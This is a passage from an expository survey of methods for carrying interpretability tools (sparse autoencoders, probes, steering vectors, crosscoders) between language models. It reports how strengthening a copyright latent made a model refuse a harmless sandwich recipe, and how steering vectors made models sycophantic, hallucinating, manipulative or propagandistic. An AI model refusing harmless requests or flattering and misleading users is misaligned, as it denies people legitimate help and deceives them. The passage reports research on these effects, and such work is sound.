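$$\begin{aligned} f(h_B) &= \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(D h_B + d) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) = \sigma\big((W_{\text{enc}}D)\,h_B + (W_{\text{enc}}d + b_{\text{enc}})\big) \\ \hat{h}_B &= U\big(W_{\text{dec}}f(h_B) + b_{\text{dec}}\big) + u = (U W_{\text{dec}})\,f(h_B) + (U b_{\text{dec}} + u) \end{aligned}$$

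The result has the form of an ordinary SAE for the large model. Its encoder is $W_{\text{enc}}D$, where $D$ is the matrix of the downward map, and its decoder is $U W_{\text{dec}}$, where $U$ is the matrix of the upward map. The offsets $u$ and $d$ affect only the biases.

Take the "dates" latent from the toy dictionary earlier, which has the direction (1, 0) in both the encoder and the decoder, and an encoder bias of −0.2. Suppose model B has three dimensions, and the maps are

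$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad u = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix},\quad D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\quad d = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new encoder vector is (1, 0) times $D$, or (0.3, 0, 0.4). The new bias is −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4. The new decoder vector is $U$ times (1, 0), or (1.2, 0, 1.6).

At the token "March", A's activation was (2.0, 0.1), and the upward map sends it to (2.4, 0.1, 3.7). If that is B's actual activation, the transferred latent fires at 0.3 × 2.4 + 0.4 × 3.7 − 0.4 = 1.8, as it did in A. It contributes 1.8 × (1.2, 0, 1.6) to the reconstruction, and adding the offset gives (2.16, 0, 3.38).

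Now suppose B also represents leap years, along the direction (0.8, 0, −0.6), and A doesn't. Adding one unit of this direction changes the activation to (3.2, 0.1, 3.1), and the latent still fires at 0.96 + 1.24 − 0.4 = 1.8. Every latent from A lies in the same plane of B's space, so none of them can detect leap years or write them into the reconstruction. Similarly, an SAE from Gemma 2 2B can use at most 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions in the 9B model.

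Without further training, the transferred SAEs were much worse than the originals. The table shows the share of variance each SAE left unexplained and how much the model's next-token loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation.

| Pair | Unexplained variance: original | Unexplained variance: transferred | Rise in loss: original | Rise in loss: transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
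| Pythia | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the missing dimensions are part of the explanation. In GPT-2 those dimensions can't explain much, because the round trip from medium to small and back loses them too, yet raised the loss by only 0.04. The original SAE added only 0.08 to the loss on GPT-2 small. More likely, the activations mapped from GPT-2 medium differ from those the SAE was trained on, in ways that the maps can undo but the SAE can't handle.

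The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. The 30% to 50% reduction in computation mentioned earlier is for an SAE on Pythia-160M that explains around 90% of the variance. It already accounts for the computation used by the stitch, which is about 1% of a full training run. But it applies only if the smaller model's SAE already exists. Training that SAE takes about two thirds as much computation as training one for the larger model, so anyone who needs only the larger model's SAE would do better to train it from scratch. The new SAE also inherits latents that never fire, and for small dictionaries the stitch takes more computation than it saves.

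### Probes and steering vectors

A probe trained on a small model, like an encoder vector, can be used on a larger model by mapping the larger model's activations down to the smaller model's space. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight yes-or-no classification tasks and applied them to activations mapped down from Pythia-160M. The probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. The researchers also tried probes that use only 1 to 50 SAE latents. Without retraining, these beat randomly chosen latents on most tasks but did badly at identifying programming code and human languages. When the researchers kept the transferred latents and retrained only the classifier on top, it nearly matched one built from the larger model's own SAE.

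The upward map carries a steering vector from the small model to the large one. For the language experiment, Chen and colleagues computed the vector as the difference between Gemma's average activation on text in another language and on English text. They then fixed the strength of this direction while generating replies to 163 prompts that didn't ask for any particular language. The table gives the percentage of replies in the target language for 8 of the 20 languages. Without steering, the percentage was 1% or less in every case.

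| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Portuguese | 76 | 63 | 9 | 62 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |

In the 9B model, the French and Portuguese vectors from 2B work far better than the model's own, probably because the model's own vectors were poor estimates. Chen and colleagues scored transfer by dividing the success rate of the transferred vector by that of the model's own and capping the result at 1. A language can therefore score high because the model's own vector works badly, which affects their finding that transfer either works well or hardly at all. From 2B to 9B, eight languages score above 0.85, but in six of them the 9B model's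 own vector worked at most 9% of the time, and in Polish and Romanian neither vector worked more than about 1% of the time.

The results from 9B to 2B are easier to interpret because all of the 2B model's own vectors worked at least 19% of the time. Six of the transferred vectors worked more than 80% as often as the 2B model's corresponding vectors, nine worked 15% as often or less, and five fell in between. The top six were for German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese.

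Languages that are more common in web text transferred better. The maps were trained on mostly English web text, which contains little Czech or Hungarian, so the failures may come from the maps rather than from any difference between the models. Training the maps on text in many languages would help distinguish these explanations. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that steering chat versions of Gemma to follow instructions about format gave weak results because the maps' training text lacked the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

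### Which features survive the move?

To find out which kinds of features transfer, Chen and colleagues divided latents into structural and semantic ones. They had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping its grammar and punctuation but replacing its meaning. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A latent that fires on all the versions, such as one for the last comma in a list, counts as structural. A latent for food fires on only some of them, so it counts as semantic.

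They then measured how well each latent kept its role after transfer. At each token, they multiplied the latent's activation by its direct contribution to the score of the actual next token, then correlated these products between the original latent and its transferred copy. This measure reflects both when the latent activates and part of its effect on the output, but it leaves out any influence that passes through later layers.

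In GPT-2, structural latents consistently transferred fairly well, while semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings and keep much the same mechanisms for grammar. The way the maps were trained could also produce this pattern. Because structural latents fire more often, getting them right reduces the squared error more, so training would favour them even if the models shared both kinds equally.

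A few latents with known functions kept them when transferred from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Two had the signature of features that regulate prediction confidence in both models. Another made an attention head less active in each model, but in GPT-2 medium it also made a different head more active, so a transferred latent can gain a new function while keeping its old one.

Each of the three pairs comes from a single model family. The two Pythia models share training data and a tokenizer, as do the two GPT-2 models. The Gemma models also share a tokenizer, and both learned from a larger teacher model. Chen and colleagues leave other pairs to future work, so their results don't show whether a linear map would carry a feature from, say, Gemma to Llama. A direction that correctly detects a concept in another company's model could still fail to steer that model.

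### Does a good stitch mean shared content?

A working stitch shows that B's later layers can use A's activations, but not that the two models represent the same things. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, demonstrated this with two networks, one trained to sort plain patches of colour into ten classes and the other to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. They ran colour patches through the first network and trained a stitch so that the second would answer with a different digit for each colour. The combined network gave the assigned digit 100% of the time at every layer they tried, although the patches contained nothing like a digit. Stitching also worked when they replaced the colour network with random noise scattered around ten random points.

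Smith and colleagues think these stitches worked mainly because the representations formed well-separated clusters. For perfect accuracy, the map only has to move each cluster to a place where the digit network gives the required answer, whatever the cluster represents. *Model Stitching* (2023) had already reported stitches that worked between surprisingly distant layers, and considered that a stitch might only need to pass on the class. It still defended the method because what a network can do with a representation is easier to interpret than a geometric score.

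Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, blame how researchers usually train the map. Task loss matching, which both Bansal and colleagues and Smith and colleagues used, rewards the map when the final answer is right, so the map can succeed by producing activations that B would never produce by itself. Direct matching, which Chen and colleagues used, rewards the map for reproducing B's own activation on the same input.

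Balogh and Jelasity tested both methods on image classifiers. Within one network, each layer should match itself best. This always held with direct matching, but with task loss matching it held only 64% of the time in ResNet-18 and 24% in a small vision transformer. They then compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights, where each layer should best match the layer at the same depth. Judged by the stitched network's accuracy, direct matching found the right layer 66% of the time in ResNet-18 and task loss matching 35%. In the vision transformer, the rates were only 12% and 10%, close to guessing. Direct matching therefore avoids the worst failures, but stitching accuracy is still a poor guide to which layers correspond in transformers, the design most language models use.

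Smith and colleagues worked only with image and audio networks. Predicting text is also a harder test than sorting inputs into ten classes, because a stitch between language models has to supply enough information to predict tens of thousands of different tokens in all kinds of text. It is hard to see how random clusters could do that.

A subtler version of the objection does apply to language models. Suppose model A recognises French by its accented letters and model B by its grammar. These cues nearly always occur together in web text, so a map trained on such text would link the two directions, and the vector from A might well make B reply in French. The difference would appear only with unusual text, such as French typed without accents.

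In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) designed a test for such differences. They start with random noise and adjust it until the front network represents it almost exactly as it represents some real image. The other network may still represent the two inputs very differently. They train the stitch on these artificial inputs, with the second network's responses as the target, and then test it on real images. If the two networks ignore different things, the stitch fails. Ordinary image classifiers and ones hardened against deliberately misleading images were less similar to each other by this test than earlier stitching had suggested. The method would need changes for language models, because tokens, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted by tiny amounts.

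A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, since there may be no good linear map or training may not have found one. This makes it difficult to use stitching to show that a feature is exclusive to one model.

### Anchors, and maps without paired text

Relative representations avoid the need to train a map. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues introduced them in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (2023). They choose example inputs, called anchors, and run them through both models. In each model, they then represent a new input by the cosines between its activation and each anchor's activation. With 300 anchors, the representation has 300 numbers in both models, even if the models have different widths.

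Suppose A represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new input as (0.6, 0.8). The input's relative representation, which lists its cosines with the anchors, is (0.6, 0.8). If B has the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees, its anchors are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the new input is (−0.8, 0.6), and the cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8. If B instead stretches A's first axis threefold, the new input becomes (1.8, 0.8) and the cosines change to 0.91 and 0.41. Relative representations therefore need the models to agree up to a rotation and a change of scale, while the theorem of Roeder and colleagues allows any invertible linear map.

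*Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses the term "zero-shot stitching" for joining networks without a trained layer in between. With relative representations, this works only if the second half is trained from the start to take cosines as its input. The later layers of a finished language model were trained on ordinary activations, so they can't take relative representations directly.

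Both methods need the two models to process some of the same inputs, or at least paired ones. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement for text embeddings, which are single vectors that each represent a whole text and are mostly used for search. Its method, vec2vec, trains small networks to translate each model's embeddings into a shared space and then into the other model's space. Without pairs, there is no correct translation to compare against, so training uses indirect requirements: translated vectors should be hard to tell apart from the other model's real ones, a vector translated there and back should return to its starting point, and texts that were close together should stay close.

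This is stronger evidence of shared structure than a stitch, because the method isn't given matching pairs of vectors. But it is less direct evidence about features inside a language model. The translators are nonlinear, so their success doesn't show that a linear map would be enough. Developers also train embedding models to place similar texts near each other, so two such models share an arrangement that the residual streams of two chat models may not. And the embedding models produce one vector per text, which is too coarse to transfer a latent that fires on a single word.

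## Can one dictionary describe two models at once?

A stitching map can only carry features that researchers have already found in one of the models. A crosscoder finds features in two or more models at once. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on the models together, with one set of latents and a separate decoder for each model, so researchers don't have to match two dictionaries afterwards. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, where they also use them to follow features through the layers of a single model. The paper is a research update from Anthropic, and they ask readers to treat it like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

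### One set of latents, two decoders

Training uses pairs of activations, one from each model, at the same point in the same text. (If the models have different tokenizers, a method such as window expansion supplies the pairs.) For activations $h_A$ and $h_B$, the crosscoder computes

$$\begin{aligned} f &= \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^A h_A + W_{\text{enc}}^B h_B + b_{\text{enc}}\big) \\ \hat{h}_A &= W_{\text{dec}}^A f + b_{\text{dec}}^A, \qquad \hat{h}_B = W_{\text{dec}}^B f + b_{\text{dec}}^B \end{aligned}$$

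Each latent has one encoder vector per model. The crosscoder takes the dot product of each vector with its model's activations and adds the two results to get a single strength for the latent. Both decoders use these same strengths.

In the stitching example, A's activation on the token "March" was (2.0, 0.1) and B's was (2.4, 0.1, 3.7). Suppose the "dates" latent has the encoder vectors (0.5, 0) for A and (0.15, 0, 0.2) for B, and a bias of −0.3. The dot products of these vectors with the activations are 1.0 for A and 1.1 for B, so the latent's strength is 1.0 + 1.1 − 0.3 = 1.8. If its decoder vectors are (1, 0) for A and (1.2, 0, 1.6) for B, and B's decoder bias is (0, 0, 0.5), the reconstructions are (1.8, 0) for A and (2.16, 0, 3.38) for B, with squared errors of 0.05 and 0.17.

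The loss adds the errors of both models to a sparsity penalty:

$$L = \lVert h_A - \hat{h}_A \rVert^2 + \lVert h_B - \hat{h}_B \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \big( \lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert \big)$$

where $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are the decoder vectors of latent $i$.

A crosscoder treats two directions as one feature if they are active on the same inputs, so a shared latent is mainly evidence about what the models detect. Even that evidence is imperfect, because a latent could fire almost entirely because of model A's activation, and model B's decoder would still learn whatever B's activations tend to contain at those tokens.

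### Which model does a latent belong to?

The lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors indicate how much it contributes to each model. The relative decoder norm for model A is

$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A shared latent with a norm of 1.0 in both A and B has a relative norm of 1.0/2.0 = 0.5. A latent with norms of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B has a relative norm of 0.9/1.0 = 0.9, so it is nearly exclusive to A. A latent with a relative norm of exactly 1 contributes nothing to B's reconstruction.

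The "dates" latent above has norms of 1 and 2. Both models clearly use it, but its relative norm is only 0.33 because B's activations are longer. If we halve those activations before training, B's decoder vector shrinks with them and the relative norm becomes 0.5. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore rescale both models' activations to the same median length. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, define relative norm differently. They divide the difference between the norms by the larger norm and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. This gives 0.94 for the nearly exclusive latent, so a cut-off of 0.9 is easier to pass on their scale.

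Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The relative norms separated the latents into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each, with between four and five thousand latents in each exclusive group. Most of the exclusive latents were hard to interpret. Nearly all the shared latents had similar decoder directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way, which would mean that both models detect the concepts but respond to them differently.

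### How the penalty can create exclusive latents

The three clear groups may be due in large part to the sparsity penalty. Minder and colleagues identified two ways it can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has a length of 1.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.15 in the base model, and its latent fires with a strength of 1. For a feature of length $c$ and a decoder norm of $n$, the loss is $(c - n)^2 + \lambda n$. The loss is smallest at $n = c - \lambda/2$, or at $n = 0$ if that value is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the norm is 0.8 in the fine-tuned model and 0 in the base model, so the latent appears exclusive to the fine-tuned model even though the base model has a weaker version of the same feature.

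In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses two latents for a feature that both models have. Suppose the feature has a strength of 1.8 and a norm of 1 in each model. One shared latent adds 1.8 × (1 + 1) = 3.6 to the penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$. A pair of latents, one with norms of 1 and 0 and the other with norms of 0 and 1, also adds 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6. The reconstructions are identical too, so the training loss doesn't favor the shared latent.

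To see how often this happens, Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It produced 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model. For each one, they found the multiple of its chat-model contribution that best fitted the base model's activations, and divided this by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is missing from the base model, and near 1 means it is equally present in both. They computed the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error, since decoupling leaves the feature in the reconstruction and shrinkage leaves it in the error. Most of the latents failed this test of whether they were exclusive to the chat model.

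Their remedy is BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of tokens, up to an average of $k$ per token. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a small norm to zero, and a decoupled pair uses two of the limited places instead of the one a shared latent needs. In this version, most of the latents that looked exclusive to the chat model passed the test. Some responded to false statements by the user, and others to requests that the chat model refuses.

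They also tested whether the relative norm can be used to find latents that affect behaviour. They added the chat model's contributions from selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far its predictions were from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the selected latents with the most extreme norms closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens tested, while the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the more extreme half did no better than the other. The two crosscoders captured about the same amount of the difference overall, so the penalty mostly affected which latents looked exclusive to one model.

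### Why the joint loss favours shared latents

BatchTopK has the opposite bias, toward shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each of the two models and an exclusive latent that lowers it by 1.0 in only one. BatchTopK selects the shared latent because it lowers the total error by 1.2, even though the exclusive latent matters more to its own model. When the researchers removed this bias by letting each model select its latents separately, more latents looked exclusive to the chat model. But more of these were also decoupled, and the number of genuinely exclusive latents didn't rise.

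The exclusive latents that do form can be hard to use. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) found that they tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things. This may be because a latent that helps only one model has to be useful on many inputs to compete.

This bias matters more when the models have less in common. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them. It concludes that the standard loss overestimates what two models share when their activations differ substantially.

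### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken address this bias with the dedicated-feature crosscoder. Before training, they reserve some latents for A and some for B, and leave the rest shared. The crosscoder reconstructs each model from its own latents and the shared ones. A latent reserved for A has no connection to B, so its relative norm is exactly 1, and B's error does not affect the latent's training.

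They tested the design on artificial data, where the right answer is known. They represented 2,048 concepts as random directions in 256 dimensions and made 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other. To imitate a different architecture, they changed the directions in model B with a random linear map and an offset. They trained the crosscoders on 800 million pairs of activations and counted a concept as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with some latent's direction.

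The dedicated-feature crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably usual for real models. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with reserved latents.

Reserving latents generally raised the rate of false positives. Some reserved latents represented concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for safety audits, because an auditor can discard a false alarm but can't investigate a feature that never appears. That is reasonable if auditors check the features they find. The test also favoured the method because each concept was either fully shared or fully exclusive, whereas real models may share a concept only partly.

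### Llama and Qwen, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared two pairs of real models with different architectures, which they describe as a first for crosscoders. The first pair was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The second was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. For each pair of models, they trained crosscoders on 100 million aligned pairs of activations from around the middle of the models, half from web text and half from chat. The crosscoders had 131,072 latents, with about 200 active per token. They reserved 5% of the latents (roughly 6,550) for each model and left the other 90% shared.

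Reserving latents did not make the dictionary worse overall. On Llama and Qwen, dictionaries with and without reserved latents both explained 81.7% of the variance, and their explanations were about equally accurate.

One of Qwen's reserved latents controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened the latent, Qwen produced propaganda, and when they weakened it, Qwen gave a more truthful answer. Narrower latents promoted the government's positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had a reserved latent for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim of American superiority. In tests on 30 prompts, steering with the party-alignment or exceptionalism latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in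 the other.

The party-alignment latent is named for its effect, but its automatic explanation, based on the texts where it fires, describes Chinese human rights issues, political dissent and the persecution of activists. Llama presumably represents these subjects too. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction for the concept with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. A latent can therefore be exclusive to one model even if both models represent the concept.

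The second pair produced another party-alignment latent, in the DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, which weakens it as a replication. GPT-OSS had a latent for identifying itself as ChatGPT and another, which the researchers had not expected, for refusing requests on copyright grounds. Strengthening the copyright latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work, and its replies became much less coherent.

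### The exclusivity score

With real models, there is no list of true concepts to check against. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore test whether a latent's effect can move to the other model by a route that doesn't involve the crosscoder:

1. Train a stitching map between the two models on separate data.
2. Use the map to carry the latent's decoder vector into the other model.
3. Steer each model with its own version of the vector, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open-ended prompts such as "Tell me something".
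4. Ask Claude 4.1 Opus to rate how similar the effects are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
5. Subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 therefore means the effect did not transfer. The researchers first exclude latents that have no clear effect in their own model, since those could not transfer.

They sampled 500 latents of each kind from both crosscoders. The scores of the reserved latents were concentrated at 5. The standard crosscoder has no reserved latents, so they took the 500 with the most extreme relative norms for each model. More of these scored 1, meaning their effects transferred almost perfectly. The most extreme latents for Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89, so they still contributed to Qwen's reconstruction. All the political latents above scored 5, as did the three from the second pair.

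A score of 5 can also simply mean that the stitching map failed. When Chen and colleagues moved a Czech vector from Gemma 2 9B to the 2B model, it hardly ever worked, although the 2B model's own Czech vector worked far more often. This test would therefore make Czech look exclusive to the 9B model.

The same thing may have happened with Llama and Qwen. One latent made Llama write about floating islands, while the transferred vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", and this difference earned the maximum score of 5. Llama's reserved latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather also scored 5, but Qwen very likely has some representation of hiking trails. To show that a feature is exclusive to one model, researchers would also have to search the other model for its own direction for the concept and fail to find one.

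### Does the number of exclusive latents measure the difference?

The researchers chose the 5% before training, so these results don't show that about 5% of each model's features are exclusive. When they used the same two models but reserved 1%, they got 1,310 exclusive latents per model, and when they reserved 3%, they got 3,932.

Suppose we trained a dedicated-feature crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama, again with 5% of the latents reserved for each. Neither copy would have any exclusive features. The reserved latents could still lower the reconstruction error for their own copy, so they would be used in training, probably for features that the shared latents had missed. The result would be thousands of working latents that looked exclusive.

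The reserved sets for Llama and Qwen are consistent with this. Of Qwen's 6,553 reserved latents, 5,129 were active and interpretable, as were 4,133 of Llama's. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as potentially concerning. Most of these dealt with general safety subjects, and the same subjects often appeared in both sets. For example, 60 of Qwen's latents and 96 of Llama's concerned violence, while 51 and 35 concerned hacking. Both models refuse requests on such subjects in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour by different internal mechanisms, but acknowledge that many of the latents could be false positives. Latent decoupling, which splits a shared concept into two latents, would produce the same pattern.

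The particular features also depend on the size of the reserved sets and on the random seed:

| Feature | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party alignment (Qwen) | Found | Found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending (Qwen) | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong's status (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
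| Taiwan's status (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | 1 of 3 |
| South China Sea (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | 1 of 3 |

The standard crosscoder also found a broad version of the party-alignment feature, but 1,897 latents had more extreme relative norms, so an auditor who checked only the top thousand would have missed it. Every run found this feature, which is good evidence that it reflects something in Qwen. The evidence is much weaker for a feature that appeared in one run out of five, and a run that misses a feature doesn't show that the models agree on it.

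Standard crosscoders don't fix the number of exclusive latents in advance, but the count depends on the loss and the cut-off. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* reports many more exclusive latents for the dense model than for the mixture-of-experts model. This might reflect a real difference, but the evidence would be stronger if the imbalance persisted under several loss settings. Two copies of one model trained from different seeds would provide a baseline for the count, as with separate dictionaries.

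### Moving a steering vector through the shared latents

The shared latents offer another way to translate a direction between models. Jiralerspong and Bricken started with a vector that makes Llama sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and agrees with them excessively. They had derived the vector without using the crosscoder. To translate it for Qwen, they did the following:

1. Find the ten shared latents whose decoder vectors in Llama have the highest cosine with the sycophancy vector.
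2. Take the decoder vectors of the same ten latents in Qwen, and average them, using the cosines as weights.
3. Scale the result to the length of the original vector.

If there were only two latents, with cosines of 0.4 and 0.2, the new vector would be two thirds of the first latent's Qwen direction plus one third of the second's, before scaling.

Steering Qwen with the translated vector made it flatter and agree with users much as Llama had. A vector for hallucination made both models invent Nobel Prize winners. A vector for evil had less similar effects, making Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative and predatory.

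No single latent represented sycophancy. The closest had a cosine of 0.38 with the vector, and its explanation refers to emotional language and narcissistic personalities. Others among the ten concerned sarcasm, marketing and formal business letters. If their directions in Llama were perpendicular, the ten together would account for about 62% of the vector's squared length. If they overlap, the share is probably lower. The behaviour persisted after the translation despite this incomplete match.

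Jiralerspong and Bricken call this strong evidence that the crosscoder has aligned the two models. Their examples show that the shared latents can carry an effect between families. But some of the ten latents concern assistant greetings and promotional writing, which could make a model sound friendlier by themselves. A fairer test would score many replies and compare them with replies produced using ten randomly chosen shared latents.

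### More than two models

A crosscoder can have any number of decoders. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, then looked for groups of layers that tended to share latents. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another, but the middle layers of the smallest model were grouped separately from those of the two larger models. This suggests that larger models develop new kinds of representation in their middle layers, though the researchers had not yet examined which latents caused the split. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to compare snapshots of a language model during training and track when features emerge and how they change.

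Universal sparse autoencoders, which Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) developed for image models, also share one set of latents across models and have a separate decoder for each. A crosscoder's encoder adds up contributions from every model's activations, while a universal sparse autoencoder encodes one model's activation at a time and trains every decoder to reconstruct its own model's activation from the result. Each latent must therefore be detectable from each model separately, which is a stricter test than a crosscoder applies. This also makes universal sparse autoencoders less suitable for finding features exclusive to one model, because a latent that only one model can activate is of little use for reconstructing the others' activations.

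If two models have the same width, such as two copies of BERT (an older Google language model) trained from different seeds, a joint sparse autoencoder can use a single decoder. We first find the rotation that brings one model's activations as close as possible to the other's, then train one ordinary sparse autoencoder on both sets. Each latent has the same direction and length in both models, apart from the rotation, so this tests whether the models arrange features the same way as well as whether they detect the same ones. But a rotation can't remove stretching, so if one model's activations are a stretched version of the other's, the autoencoder may learn separate latents for a feature that a crosscoder could represent with one.

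## Does a shared feature have the same effect in each model?

A latent that a crosscoder shares between two models is evidence that both detect a concept, but the models may not use it the same way. Suppose models A and B both have a direction that separates good restaurant reviews from bad ones. In A, the later layers rely on this direction to choose the next word, so pushing an activation along it changes "awful" to "great". In B, the later layers get the same information from another direction, so the same push changes nothing. A probe would work equally well in both models, so researchers have to steer each model and compare the results to find the difference.

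Even within a single model, the direction that best detects a concept is often not the one that most changes the model's behaviour, which complicates comparing effects across models.

### Detecting and steering within one model

In a simple hypothetical case, activations have two independent coordinates, and both are higher by 1 on average for positive reviews than for negative ones, so the mean difference is (1, 1). Among reviews with the same sentiment, the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9. The best linear probe divides each coordinate of the mean difference by its variance, which gives (1, 0.11) and so puts little weight on the noisy second coordinate. If the activations follow a bell curve, this probe ranks a random positive review above a random negative one 77% of the time, compared with 67% for a probe along the mean difference. But if the later layers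 use both coordinates, the better probe is a poor steering vector, because it hardly changes the second one.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, all trained to follow instructions. They built a series of directions that runs from something close to the best linear probe to the mean difference:

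$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With a small $\lambda$, the direction puts little weight on noisy coordinates, as a probe should. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches that of the mean difference.

They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, reading and steering each model a little below the middle of its layers. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and measured how much steering raised the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the shift from words like "terrible" to words like "great". Stronger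 steering usually has a larger effect, so they compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same small amount.

They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a random example of the concept scores higher than a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probes reached 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference, for both concepts in all three models. In a check across ten depths, the same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

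For truthfulness, the best probe direction and those near it had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference, which Sadeghi and Becker attribute largely to using different texts for the two tests. In the most extreme case, Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness was barely better than guessing as a probe but still steered the model.

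### Two transfer rules

Probes and steering vectors also need different transfer rules. Suppose B's activation is always A's with the first coordinate tripled, so (2, 1) in A becomes (6, 1) in B. We want to transfer the direction (1, 1).

Steering A with this direction moves its activation from (2, 1) to (3, 2). The matching activation in B moves from (6, 1) to (9, 2), a change of (3, 1). The map that converts A's activations to B's therefore also converts the steering vector.

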